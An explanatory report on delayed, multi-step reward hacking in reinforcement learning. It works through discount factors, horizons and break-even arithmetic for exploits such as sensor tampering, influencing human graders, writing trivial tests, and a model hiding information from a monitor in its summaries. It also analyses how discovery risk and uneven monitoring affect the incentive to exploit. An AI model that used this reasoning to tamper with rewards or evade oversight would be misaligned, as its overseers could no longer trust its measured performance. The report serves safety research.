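# Reward hacks that need advance setup, and how the planning horizon makes them worthwhile

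## What a delayed exploit is, and what a horizon is

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a measuring system gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Sometimes the behaviour that earns the most reward is something the designer would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Many reward hacks work immediately, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a good rating for that reply. A delayed exploit is a reward hack that needs preparation. The machine first blocks a sensor, influences the person who will grade it later, or writes itself an easy test, and its reward goes up only afterwards. It could have used the preparation time to earn reward honestly, so the appeal of a delayed exploit depends on how much later rewards count, which a horizon measures.

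### The basic terms

Suppose a warehouse robot pushes boxes into a chute. A camera above the chute counts the boxes, and the robot earns one point for each box counted.

The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step, it receives a description of the current state, such as where the robot and the boxes are and which way the camera points, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which may be zero. An episode is one run of the task, such as one shift. When the episode ends, the training algorithm stops adding up reward and the warehouse returns to its starting arrangement. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes that rule.

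The intended reward is for boxes in the chute, which is what the designer wants. The observed reward is the camera's count, and it is the only reward the training algorithm receives. The two agree while the camera works properly.

### Return and the discount factor

Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards. Usually the sum is a weighted one. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

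G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₂ the reward for the action after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a box the robot delivers ten steps from now counts for 0.35 of a point, and a box delivered fifty steps from now counts for about 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the same two boxes count for 0.90 and 0.61. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and such training is called myopic.

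*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, says the discount factor γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) adds that training with large neural networks tends to become unstable when γ is close to 1, so engineers now tune γ, which they once treated as part of the task. But changing γ can change which behaviour is best. In the paper's smallest example, one path gives a reward of 0.5 twice, and the other gives 0 and then 2. When γ is below 1/3, the best policy takes the first path, although its undiscounted total is half as large.

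### Why 1/(1−γ) measures the horizon

If the robot delivers one box at every step forever, its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … Multiplying the series by γ gives the same series without the leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). This number is the effective horizon. The endless stream of discounted boxes is worth as much as 10 boxes at full value when γ = 0.9, and 100 when γ = 0.99.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats γ as the probability that the agent survives a given cycle. If the robot has a one in ten chance of permanent shutdown after each step, it can expect to complete ten steps in all, the same figure as before.

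The horizon is not a wall, though. At γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99 the first hundred carry about 63%, so roughly a third of the weight lies further out. Other authors therefore draw the line elsewhere. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) puts the effective horizon where half the weight has gone, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it where all but a chosen share ε has gone. The three conventions give quite different numbers for the same agent:

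| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps that carry half the weight | Steps that carry 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 |

A reward just past an agent's horizon of 1/(1−γ) still counts for more than a third of its undiscounted value. Rewards from delayed exploits can be large, so one that arrives just past the horizon could easily determine what the agent does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) states that an agent almost ignores rewards outside the horizon during training, which is fair for rewards several horizons away but too strong for those just past it.

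An effective horizon is a number of steps, and a step can last a millisecond or a day. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), on the control of a rocket-type engine, converts a physical time window to steps by dividing it by the length of a step. A robot that acts once a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 steps, or 100 seconds. If its engineers make it act ten times a second without changing γ, those 100 steps last only ten seconds.

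### A hard cut-off instead of a fade

The alternative to discounting is to count the next H rewards in full and ignore all later ones. Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish a fixed endpoint, like the end of a shift, where the agent has fewer and fewer steps left to plan for, from one that moves forward with each step, so that the agent always looks H steps ahead. The corresponding quantity in training is the optimization horizon M, the number of steps, including the current one, whose rewards can influence how an action is trained or chosen. Setting M = 1 again gives myopic training.

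A cut-off gives no value to a payoff that arrives even one step too late, whatever its size, whereas discounting with any γ above zero lets a large enough payoff make up for any finite delay. Kaelbling and colleagues built a small environment where the best action depends on which method is used. The agent picks one of three actions, each of which leads to a steady stream of reward after a different wait. With a cut-off at H = 5, the actions are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The best action also depends on the parameters. With a cut-off at H = 1000 the second action is best, and with discounting at γ = 0.2 the first is best.

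Real training often has both a discount factor and episodes that end. A robot with γ = 0.99 and 20-step episodes gains nothing from a plan that yields its reward only at step 50.

In this report, "effective horizon" refers only to how much later rewards count. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses the term for an unrelated measure of how hard an environment is to learn. That measure is roughly the number of steps of lookahead search an algorithm would need to find the next best action if it judged the positions at the end of the search by playing on at random.

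### Single-step and multi-step reward hacks

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method meant to prevent delayed exploits, splits reward hacks into two categories. In a single-step hack, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, the agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return.

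If the robot holds a photograph of a box under the camera and the camera counts it, that is a single-step hack. Now suppose there is a mirror near the chute. The robot spends three steps pushing it into the camera's view, and from then on the camera counts every box twice. Pushing the mirror earns no reward by itself, and delivering boxes without the mirror earns only the normal reward. The robot needs to do both to get double the reward, so this is a multi-step hack. It is also a delayed exploit, because the preparation comes before the extra reward.

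The definition depends heavily on what counts as a "step". For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way that the agent could take into account. The same misconduct can therefore be a single-step or a multi-step hack. A coding model takes one step if it writes a weak test and a weak program in one uninterrupted answer, but two if it submits the test and gets a score before writing the program. The designer partly decides which kind of hack is possible by choosing where steps end.

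Single-step hacks are simpler but no less serious. Farquhar and colleagues include flattery among them, as well as code that recognises the expected test cases and returns hard-coded answers. They argue that multi-step hacks are harder to catch because there are more possible sequences to watch, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long strategy can lead into situations no human understands. They give an example from the board game Go, where top players at first thought a move by the program AlphaGo was a blunder and understood only after the game how good it was. This is harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. An overseer who watches the robot push a mirror around is in a worse position, because the step looks pointless and the overseer can't tell whether it is without knowing what comes later.

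Recent work on coding agents suggests that long tasks give agents more opportunity to hack. In *SpecBench* (2026), the largest gap on the benchmark's measure of reward hacking was 21 percentage points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. Agents attempted at least one exploit on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, though none of the exploits earned any reward. Neither result isolates the effect of the planning horizon. A bigger program also offers more places to cheat in a single step, and an agent might spend a 30-step exploit looking for a shortcut without sacrificing anything.

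### Three kinds of delayed exploit

Delayed exploits mostly differ in what the preparation is aimed at.

An agent can tamper with a sensor so that it reports more than really happened. The mirror is one example. Farquhar and colleagues simulated another, in which the agent blocks a camera with a box and then collects reward for two deliveries when the designer intended only one.

An agent can influence the person or model whose approval will decide its future rewards. For example, an office assistant might spend a week persuading a manager that reports need no sources, then get good ratings for reports without them.

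An agent can also weaken a test that its work must later pass, if it helps write that test. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote test cases and then a program, and it could choose tests that were correct but trivial to pass.

The list is incomplete. In a third experiment from the same paper, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. It learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor did not notice it. The model's earlier step passed a concealed message to its later one without changing the monitor, the decision rule or the payout. The same arithmetic applies to all of these exploits.

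### When the later gain repays the setup

An honest robot would have delivered three boxes in the three steps spent on the mirror. Those three lost points, suitably discounted, are the setup cost. Without discounting, the honest robot earns 4 points in a four-step shift and the mirror-pusher earns 2. If the shift is extended to ten steps with nothing else changed, the honest robot earns 10 points and the mirror-pusher earns 14.

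A longer horizon can also make longer preparation worthwhile. Hutter describes an agent that can collect one point per step for l steps if it first goes √l steps without any. Its best plan is to wait 10 steps and then collect for 100 if its lifetime is 110 steps, but to wait 100 and then collect for 10,000 if its lifetime is 10,100. If its lifetime has no limit, it puts off collecting indefinitely and earns nothing, so far-sightedness can fail even at maximizing the agent's own reward.

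A longer horizon does not always favour the delayed option. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch pays 10 immediately and the other pays 0, then 50, then −50. The delayed branch wins only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. An exploit that somebody eventually discovers and punishes would follow the same pattern of a delayed gain and then a loss.

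Some setups require giving up almost no reward. In the test-writing experiment, the model's first reward depended on whether its tests were valid and correct, not on how thorough they were, so an easy test could score as well as a demanding one. Even a small weight on future reward would then be enough to make the exploit worthwhile. The mirror exploit requires a larger weight because the robot gives up points during the setup. The break-even discount factor, γ*, is the value of γ at which the exploit and honest work are worth the same. It depends on how long the setup takes, how much reward the agent gives up in the meantime, and how much more it earns afterwards.

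## The break-even calculation

Whether a delayed exploit is worthwhile depends only on how its rewards differ, step by step, from those of honest work. Call the difference at step t the extra reward dₜ. It is negative while the agent prepares and positive once the preparation pays off. The exploit is worth more than honest work when

d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … > 0

The cases below apply this sum to different sequences of extra rewards. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

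### An exploit that pays for ever

Suppose honest work yields a reward of h per step. The exploit yields s < h per step during k setup steps, and R > h on every step after that.

An endless stream of one point per step is worth 1/(1−γ), so honest work is worth h/(1−γ). A stream that begins k steps later is worth γ^k/(1−γ), because every reward in it arrives k steps later. The first k steps on their own are worth the difference between the two streams, which is (1−γ^k)/(1−γ). The exploit pays s over those steps and R afterwards, so it is worth

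s(1−γ^k)/(1−γ) + Rγ^k/(1−γ)

Multiplying both values by 1−γ removes the fractions. The exploit wins when

s(1−γ^k) + Rγ^k > h

Moving s to the right-hand side and collecting the terms in γ^k gives

γ^k > (h−s)/(R−s)

and the break-even discount factor is therefore

γ* = ((h−s)/(R−s))^(1/k)

With h = 1, s = 0 and R = 2, the exploit earns nothing during the setup and doubles the agent's reward afterwards, so the fraction is 1/2. A ten-step setup breaks even at γ* = 0.933, an effective horizon of about 15 steps. A hundred-step setup breaks even at 0.993, or about 145 steps. The warehouse robot needs only three steps to move its mirror, so its threshold is 0.794, or about 5 steps.

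We can write the same condition using c = h−s, the reward lost per setup step, and g = R−h, the reward gained per payoff step. The fraction becomes c/(c+g), which depends only on the ratio of c to g. Doubling every reward, or adding the same bonus to every step, therefore doesn't change the threshold.

The length of the setup matters much more than the size of the reward. At γ = 0.933, an agent just breaks even on a ten-step setup that doubles its reward. Every additional ten steps halve the reward's discounted value, so a hundred-step setup breaks even only if the exploit multiplies the reward by 1,024. For an exploit that doubles the reward, the longest worthwhile setup is 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 at 0.99 and 692 at 0.999.

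The threshold of 0.933 applies to an agent that has not started the setup. After five of the ten steps, only five remain and the threshold falls to 0.871. After nine steps it is 0.5, and once the setup is complete, even a myopic agent does better by collecting R than by going back to h. So an agent whose horizon is too short to begin the setup may still finish it if random exploration or somebody else has already completed most of the steps.

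The strength of the incentive also depends on how far γ is above the threshold. At γ = 0.94, just above break-even, the ten-step exploit is worth about 8% more than honest work. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 81% more. Noise in training could keep an advantage of a few per cent from affecting what the agent learns, but would be unlikely to hide one of 81% once the agent had tried the exploit.

### Counting a fixed number of steps

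Now suppose the agent counts the next H rewards in full and ignores everything later. Honest work earns hH. The exploit earns ks during the setup and R(H−k) afterwards, so it wins when

ks + R(H−k) > hH

which rearranges to

H > k(R−s)/(R−h)

For a ten-step setup with h = 1, s = 0 and R = 2, the break-even point is 20 steps, with ten to prepare and ten to make up the reward lost during preparation. If R is only 1.1, each payoff step recovers a tenth of a point, so the break-even point is 110 steps. The table compares the two ways of limiting the horizon for a ten-step setup with the same h and s.

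| R | γ* | Effective horizon at γ* | Break-even H without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.991 | 105 | 110 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 2.7 | 10.1 |

The two columns of steps nearly agree for small gains but diverge for large ones, because discounting, unlike a cut-off, still gives some weight to a payoff beyond the horizon. At R = 100, a ten-step setup is worthwhile for an agent whose effective horizon is under three steps. A setup longer than an agent's effective horizon therefore doesn't rule out an exploit.

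That assumption does hold with a hard cut-off. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. Holtman points out that it will never start an investment whose benefits arrive only after more than N steps, and that this makes it easier for people to oversee. In the ten-step setup with R = 2, no benefit falls within the agent's horizon when N is 10 or less. When N is between 11 and 19, the benefit within the horizon is too small to make up for the setup. The agent is indifferent at 20 and starts the setup from 21 onwards.

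*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinctions for AI systems that influence people. If the horizon is very short, the system has no time to influence them during training. If the horizon is somewhat longer, the system has time, but it loses more reward by influencing people than it gains. If the horizon is longer still, influencing them may be optimal.

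They also prove a result that doesn't require constant reward per step, for finite, deterministic problems where the agent can make one permanent change to how a person evaluates it. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. Reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps and sacrifices a fixed amount of reward, but the surplus afterwards grows with every further step, so it eventually exceeds any loss. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, but the formula for H does when reward per step is constant.

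When an agent both discounts and works in episodes of H steps, the exploit wins if

g(γ^k − γ^H) > c(1 − γ^k)

With a ten-step setup and c = g = 1, the episode must last at least 22 steps for the exploit to break even at γ = 0.99, and at least 32 steps at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9, no episode is long enough. Either a short episode or a low discount factor can therefore rule out the exploit on its own.

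### Why the setup comes early

Within an episode, the relevant H is the number of steps left. Suppose a shift lasts 100 steps, and the agent works honestly for j steps before starting a ten-step setup with R = 2. It earns j points, then nothing for ten steps, then two points for each of the remaining 90 − j steps, for a total of 180 − j. Starting at once earns 180, and each step of delay lowers the total by one point. If the agent works honestly for 80 steps first, it earns 100, the same as if it had worked honestly throughout.

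So if the setup is worth doing, it is best done at the start of the shift, and it isn't worth starting in the last 20 steps. Discounting also favors doing the setup first in an endless task, because a delay of j steps multiplies the exploit's whole net gain by γ^j. An overseer who checks only the later part of each shift would see doubled counts but never see anyone move the mirror. If the opportunity arises only halfway through the shift, the agent has to weigh the setup against the time left.

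An agent that always looks the same distance ahead does not account for when the episode ends. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between staying, which earns a steady reward, and going, which is better for a single step but worse in the long run. In an episode with a known end, the best policy is to stay until the final step and then go. An agent that replans at every step, always looking more than one step ahead, stays forever because it never treats any step as the last. If the robot in the mirror example planned this way, ignoring the end of the shift, it would have no deadline for the setup and would begin it even with five steps left.

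### Exploits that no horizon makes worthwhile, and exploits that need none

Not every exploit goes on paying. Suppose the k setup steps lead to a single extra payment B, after which the agent is back on honest pay. The exploit wins when

γ^k B > c(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1))

Dividing by γ^k gives

B > c(1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^k)

When γ is below 1, each of the k terms in the bracket is greater than 1, so the right-hand side is greater than kc. If B is no more than kc, the exploit is therefore a net loss at any such γ. With ten setup steps that each lose the agent one point, a reward of 9 is never enough. A reward of 12 breaks even at γ = 0.968, an effective horizon of about 31 steps, and a reward of 20 breaks even at 0.890, or about 9 steps. Repeating the exploit doesn't help, because the agent gives up kc again each time. A cap on rewards that kept B below kc would therefore make the exploit a net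 loss whatever the agent's horizon.

At the other extreme, the setup may sacrifice no reward. If s equals h, then c and γ* are both zero, and the exploit yields the higher return at every discount factor above zero, however long the setup takes and however small the later gain is. This would be true of a robot that could push the mirror into place with its elbow while delivering boxes at the normal rate. It was also true of the language model in the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, if an easy test scored as well as a demanding one.

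A myopic agent, with γ exactly zero, neither gains nor loses from a setup that sacrifices no reward. Whether it carries out the setup depends on chance, or on how training breaks ties. Other agents have an incentive to carry it out, but it may be tiny. At γ = 0.5, an extra point per step from step eleven onwards is worth 0.002 of a point at the start. But no loss of reward offsets that incentive, whereas in the earlier cases the agent had to give up reward first.

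### The risk of discovery

A delayed exploit may also end because somebody notices it. Suppose that after each payoff step there is a chance p that someone discovers the exploit and puts the agent back on honest pay. The extra pay at each later payoff step then needs two factors: γ for the delay, and 1−p for the chance that nobody has found out yet. The whole stream of extra pay is worth

gγ^k/(1 − γ(1−p))

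and the agent has to weigh it against a setup cost of c(1−γ^k)/(1−γ).

As γ approaches 1, the gain approaches g/p and the cost approaches kc. If the chance of discovery per step is p = 0.05, the exploit lasts 20 payoff steps on average, so a gain of one point per step is worth 20 points. With g = c = 1 and k = 10, the setup costs 10 points, so the exploit is worthwhile for a sufficiently far-sighted agent. If p is 0.2, the exploit lasts five steps on average and brings in 5 points, which is less than the setup cost. A shorter horizon reduces the gain relative to the cost, so the exploit isn't worthwhile at any γ.

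Even when the chance of discovery doesn't rule the exploit out, it raises the break-even discount factor. With p = 0.05, the factor rises from 0.933 to about 0.966, and the effective horizon from 15 steps to about 29.

Setup is often the more conspicuous part. If the same risk applies from the first setup step, and discovery costs the agent nothing except the exploit itself, every extra reward after the first step carries the combined factor γ(1−p). The original condition then holds with that factor in place of γ:

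(γ(1−p))^k > c/(c+g)

If the chance of discovery at each step, p, is 0.05, the threshold for γ rises to 0.982, an effective horizon of about 56 steps. If p is above about 0.067, no discount factor below 1 makes the ten-step setup worthwhile, even though it would permanently double the agent's reward.

Discovery risk works like discounting because γ can be read as the chance of surviving one step. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, start from the hazard rate λ, which measures how quickly the chance of survival falls over time. If the rate is constant and known, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). However, a hazard that ends the run also takes away the honest reward, whereas a discovery that only removes the mirror takes away just the extra reward.

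The result changes if the hazard rate is uncertain. Fedus and colleagues use a calculation by the biologist Peter Sozou, who assumed that the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. The average chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1+κt). This is a hyperbolic discounting curve, which in the long run falls much more slowly than an exponential one. The chance of surviving 50 steps is 0.7% with a known hazard rate of 0.1 per step, but 17% with an uncertain rate that averages 0.1.

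Suppose a company trains one robot across many warehouses, some strict and some lax, and the rate of discovery varies between them in this way. The exploit takes ten steps to set up, c = g = 1, the risk of discovery begins with the setup, and there is no other discounting. If every warehouse had a hazard of 0.1, the exploit would never be worthwhile, because e^(−1) is about 0.37 and the condition requires more than 0.5. With the varying hazard, it is worthwhile in any shift of 31 steps or more.

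The difference comes from a few lax warehouses where the exploit runs for a very long time, so that the gains there outweigh the losses in the strict ones. Under this distribution, the expected gain from an endless shift is infinite, so any finite setup would be worthwhile. This effect depends on some warehouses having almost no checks. If the hazard were at least 0.07 everywhere, the ten-step exploit would lose in every warehouse, and therefore on average. The average rate of discovery is therefore a poor guide to whether monitoring deters an exploit.

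### When a longer horizon removes the incentive

So far a longer horizon has either favoured the exploit or made no difference. It can also count against it. Suppose the exploit's extra rewards over three steps are −1, +5 and −5: a small cost, a large gain, and then a loss when somebody finds out. The exploit wins when

−1 + 5γ − 5γ² > 0

The break-even equation has two solutions, γ = (5 ± √5)/10, or about 0.28 and 0.72, and the agent prefers the exploit only when γ is between these values. This is the example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* with all rewards divided by ten. With a hard cut-off instead of discounting, the totals over one, two and three steps are −1, +4 and −1, so the agent prefers the exploit only when it looks exactly two steps ahead.

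Carroll and colleagues work through a longer case without discounting. Honest work earns the system one point per step. If the system influences the person instead, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gets 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by a point each step until it goes below zero.

| Horizon H | Honest total | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
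| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. The upper limit exists because the system chooses only once, at the start. If it could go back to honest work after step ten, just before the payoff falls to the honest rate, it would keep its 14-point lead at every longer horizon. A long horizon therefore deters this sort of exploit only if the system can neither stop in time nor escape the punishment.

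Permanent shutdown is the clearest case of an unavoidable loss. Suppose an exploit takes one unpaid step and then pays 10 points per step, against an honest rate of 1, and after each payoff step there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers it and switches the agent off for good. The exploit wins when

10γ/(1 − 0.9γ) > 1/(1−γ)

which is true only for γ between about 0.10 and 0.99. Above that range, the agent's horizon exceeds about 90 steps, and it has more to lose from shutdown than it can expect to gain before discovery. When discovery merely restored honest pay, there was no such upper limit. The penalty decides whether far-sightedness helps or hurts.

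Descartes' rule of signs limits the number of thresholds. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the discounted sum can change sign no more often than the sequence of extra rewards does. A setup followed by a lasting gain changes sign once, from minus to plus, so it has at most one threshold. An initial loss, a gain and a later loss change sign twice, so there are at most two thresholds. If the later loss is small, there is only one. For example, extra rewards of −1, +5 and −1 make the exploit attractive at every γ above about 0.21. Clickbait, with an immediate gain and a later loss of trust, changes sign once in the opposite direction, so a longer horizon can only make it less attractive.

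More complicated reward sequences can produce arbitrarily many reversals. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that for any even number of chosen values of γ, there is a problem with just two policies where the better policy changes at exactly those values. In its example, one action gives one point immediately and the other leads through a chain of rewards, and the best choice switches at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

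This takes specially chosen rewards, and Carroll and colleagues expect real influence to follow simpler patterns, with many types being first impossible, then possible but unprofitable, then permanently optimal. They did not measure any deployed system, so this is a judgement. The pattern is plausible for an exploit that lasts once it is in place, but much less plausible for one that somebody is likely to discover and punish.

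### What happens as γ approaches 1

The reversals eventually stop as the discount factor approaches 1, provided the problem has finitely many states and actions. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any such problem has at least one policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof. In a finite problem, the return of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, like the formulas above. The difference between two policies' returns is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem has finitely many starting states and finitely many policies that choose a fixed action in each state, so the ranking of these policies can change at only finitely many values of γ. Above the highest of these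 values, the ranking stays the same.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of the discount factor γ above which the set of optimal policies stays the same. It can be higher than the value from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy is always optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now, rewards of 6 and then −8 over the next two steps, and rewards of 8/3 and then −16/9 over the same two steps. The first option is worth 1 at every γ. The second is worth more than that only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the first option is always optimal from 1/2 onwards. But the third option is also worth exactly 1 at γ = 3/4, which makes both choices optimal at that one value, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

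The theorem means that beyond some horizon, looking further ahead won't change whether a delayed exploit is worthwhile. The exploit may still not be worthwhile. Near γ = 1, the policy with the higher average reward per step is better, however much reward it gives up early on. As Hutter points out, changing a finite number of rewards has no effect on an infinite average. The ten steps spent on the mirror then don't affect the comparison, and an exploit that permanently raises the reward per step is always worthwhile.

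Exploits that end, whether they give a one-time reward or a gain that lasts until discovery, have the same long-run average reward as honest work. Average reward therefore doesn't distinguish them from honest work, but Blackwell optimality does, because it also compares the total reward each policy collects along the way. This gives the conditions found earlier, which compare B with kc for a one-time reward and g/p with kc for an exploit that is eventually discovered. If those totals are also equal, Blackwell optimality uses still finer comparisons.

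The discount factor above which the best policy stops changing may be extremely close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general upper limit for it, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. In the smallest lasting exploit, one setup step with no reward leads to a reward of 2 per step, while honest behavior earns 1 per step. This example needs two states, and its threshold is γ = 1/2, an effective horizon of two steps. The general formula shows only that the horizon is below about 200 million steps, which is correct but far too loose to be useful here.

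Later work has tightened the limits on the required horizon, but they remain large. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions with random transitions where the required horizon grows like 2^(n/3), with n the number of states. At 90 states, that is on the order of a billion steps. Even without randomness, the required horizon can grow faster than any fixed power of n. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the simple exploit above needs a horizon of only about 1.44 times its setup length. Still, they show that an ordinary discount factor, such as 0.999, is not always high enough to guarantee that raising it further won't change the optimal policy.

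A better guarantee is available if only average reward matters. Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier result for deterministic problems with n states and whole-number rewards no larger than W. Once the effective horizon exceeds 8Wn³, every optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward. For the ten-step setup that doubles the agent's reward, which needs 11 states, this bound is about 21,000 steps, while the true threshold is 15. Any exploit in such a problem that permanently raises the best achievable average must therefore be worthwhile once the horizon exceeds the bound, however much reward the agent gives up during setup.

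Blackwell's theorem applies to discounting, and it has no equivalent for a hard cut-off. Carroll and colleagues construct a problem where influence earns 1 point at every step, while leaving the person alone earns ε (between 0 and 1) at the first step, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence earns more only when the number of steps is odd, so the best choice keeps alternating as the horizon grows. With a discount factor γ instead of a cut-off, the alternation disappears, because the discounted total for influence exceeds the total for leaving the person alone by 1/(1+γ) − ε. If ε = 0.25, influence is better at every discount factor. If ε = 0.75, it is better only when γ is below 1/3.

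The theorem also applies only to finite problems. Hutter's agent, which keeps putting off collecting its reward, faces an infinite one, because its future reward depends on how long it has already waited, and that time has no upper limit. No horizon is long enough to determine when it should stop waiting.

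## Tampering with the reward sensor

A setup step is worthless unless it changes a later reward. When an agent tampers with a reward sensor, its action alters the sensor, the altered sensor gives a false reading, and that reading determines the reward. Whether tampering is worthwhile under a given planning horizon depends on how many steps this process takes and how much reward it yields.

### The program and its inputs

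A reward usually comes from a sensor, which gathers information about the world, and a program called the reward function, which turns that information into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate targets for tampering.

An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the program that computes its reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that found the sequence could set its own score. In input tampering, the program stays the same but receives false information. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops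 driving.

They model both kinds in a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from cell to cell and can push rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring only diamonds to a goal area. In the version with function tampering, the program at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's cell, the user corrects the error. Two other cells hold the reward values for a rock and a diamond, and stepping on either cell switches its value between −1 and +1. The agent earns the most observed reward by setting both values to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

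In the version with input tampering, the program rewards the agent for the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent's view covers four cells. Each visit to a special cell adds a fake diamond to one part of the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens, that stays there when the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four parts of the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The fake diamonds add no reward until the agent gets there, so this is a delayed exploit.

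It is hard to say exactly where input tampering begins. A camera with a photograph held in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the relation between the reading and the features that matter for the task, such as the number of boxes in the warehouse chute. The photograph and the mirror both break that relation. But somebody has to decide which features matter and how much variation is acceptable, since a robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows. They don't count it as tampering if the reward function rewards the wrong thing and the agent simply does that thing.

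### The path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show decisions, facts about the world and rewards as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For the warehouse robot, honest work follows this path:

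action → boxes in the chute → true reading → reward

Input tampering follows another:

action → altered sensor → false reading → reward

Function tampering bypasses the reading:

action → altered reward function → reward

If the alteration lasts, as the mirror and the taped pictures do, further arrows run from it to every later reward.

An incentive requires such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For instance, the robot may be able to push the mirror, but the reflection may be too faint for the camera to register. The diagrams also contain no quantities, such as the number of steps to the mirror or the value of γ, so the break-even calculation is still necessary.

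A hard cut-off changes the diagram. The agent no longer maximizes rewards beyond the horizon, so a path that leads only to those rewards gives it no incentive. Discounting with any γ above zero keeps every path but gives distant rewards less weight.

Farquhar and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a result about myopic training. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas an agent with an optimization horizon of M = 1 has an incentive to control only the state and reward that the action produces. The M = 1 agent still gains from holding a photograph of a box under the camera, because that raises the immediate reward, but it gains nothing from pushing the mirror.

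The proof uses a criterion for a single decision, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) discusses several ways to extend such criteria to a series of decisions. A complication arises as soon as M is 2, because training then shapes the first action partly to increase the second reward, which depends on the second action. The second action has itself been shaped by a third reward that lies outside the first action's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider the effect hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary training, though they don't prove this.

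An agent may also have less incentive to tamper with a sensor that it relies on itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with the same observations as its reward function may need those observations to be accurate to act well. If the warehouse robot steers by the camera that counts its boxes, the mirror could send it after boxes that aren't there. This would reduce g, its gain per payoff step, and raise the break-even discount factor. Installing a separate camera for counting would remove this deterrent.

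### Camera Dropbox

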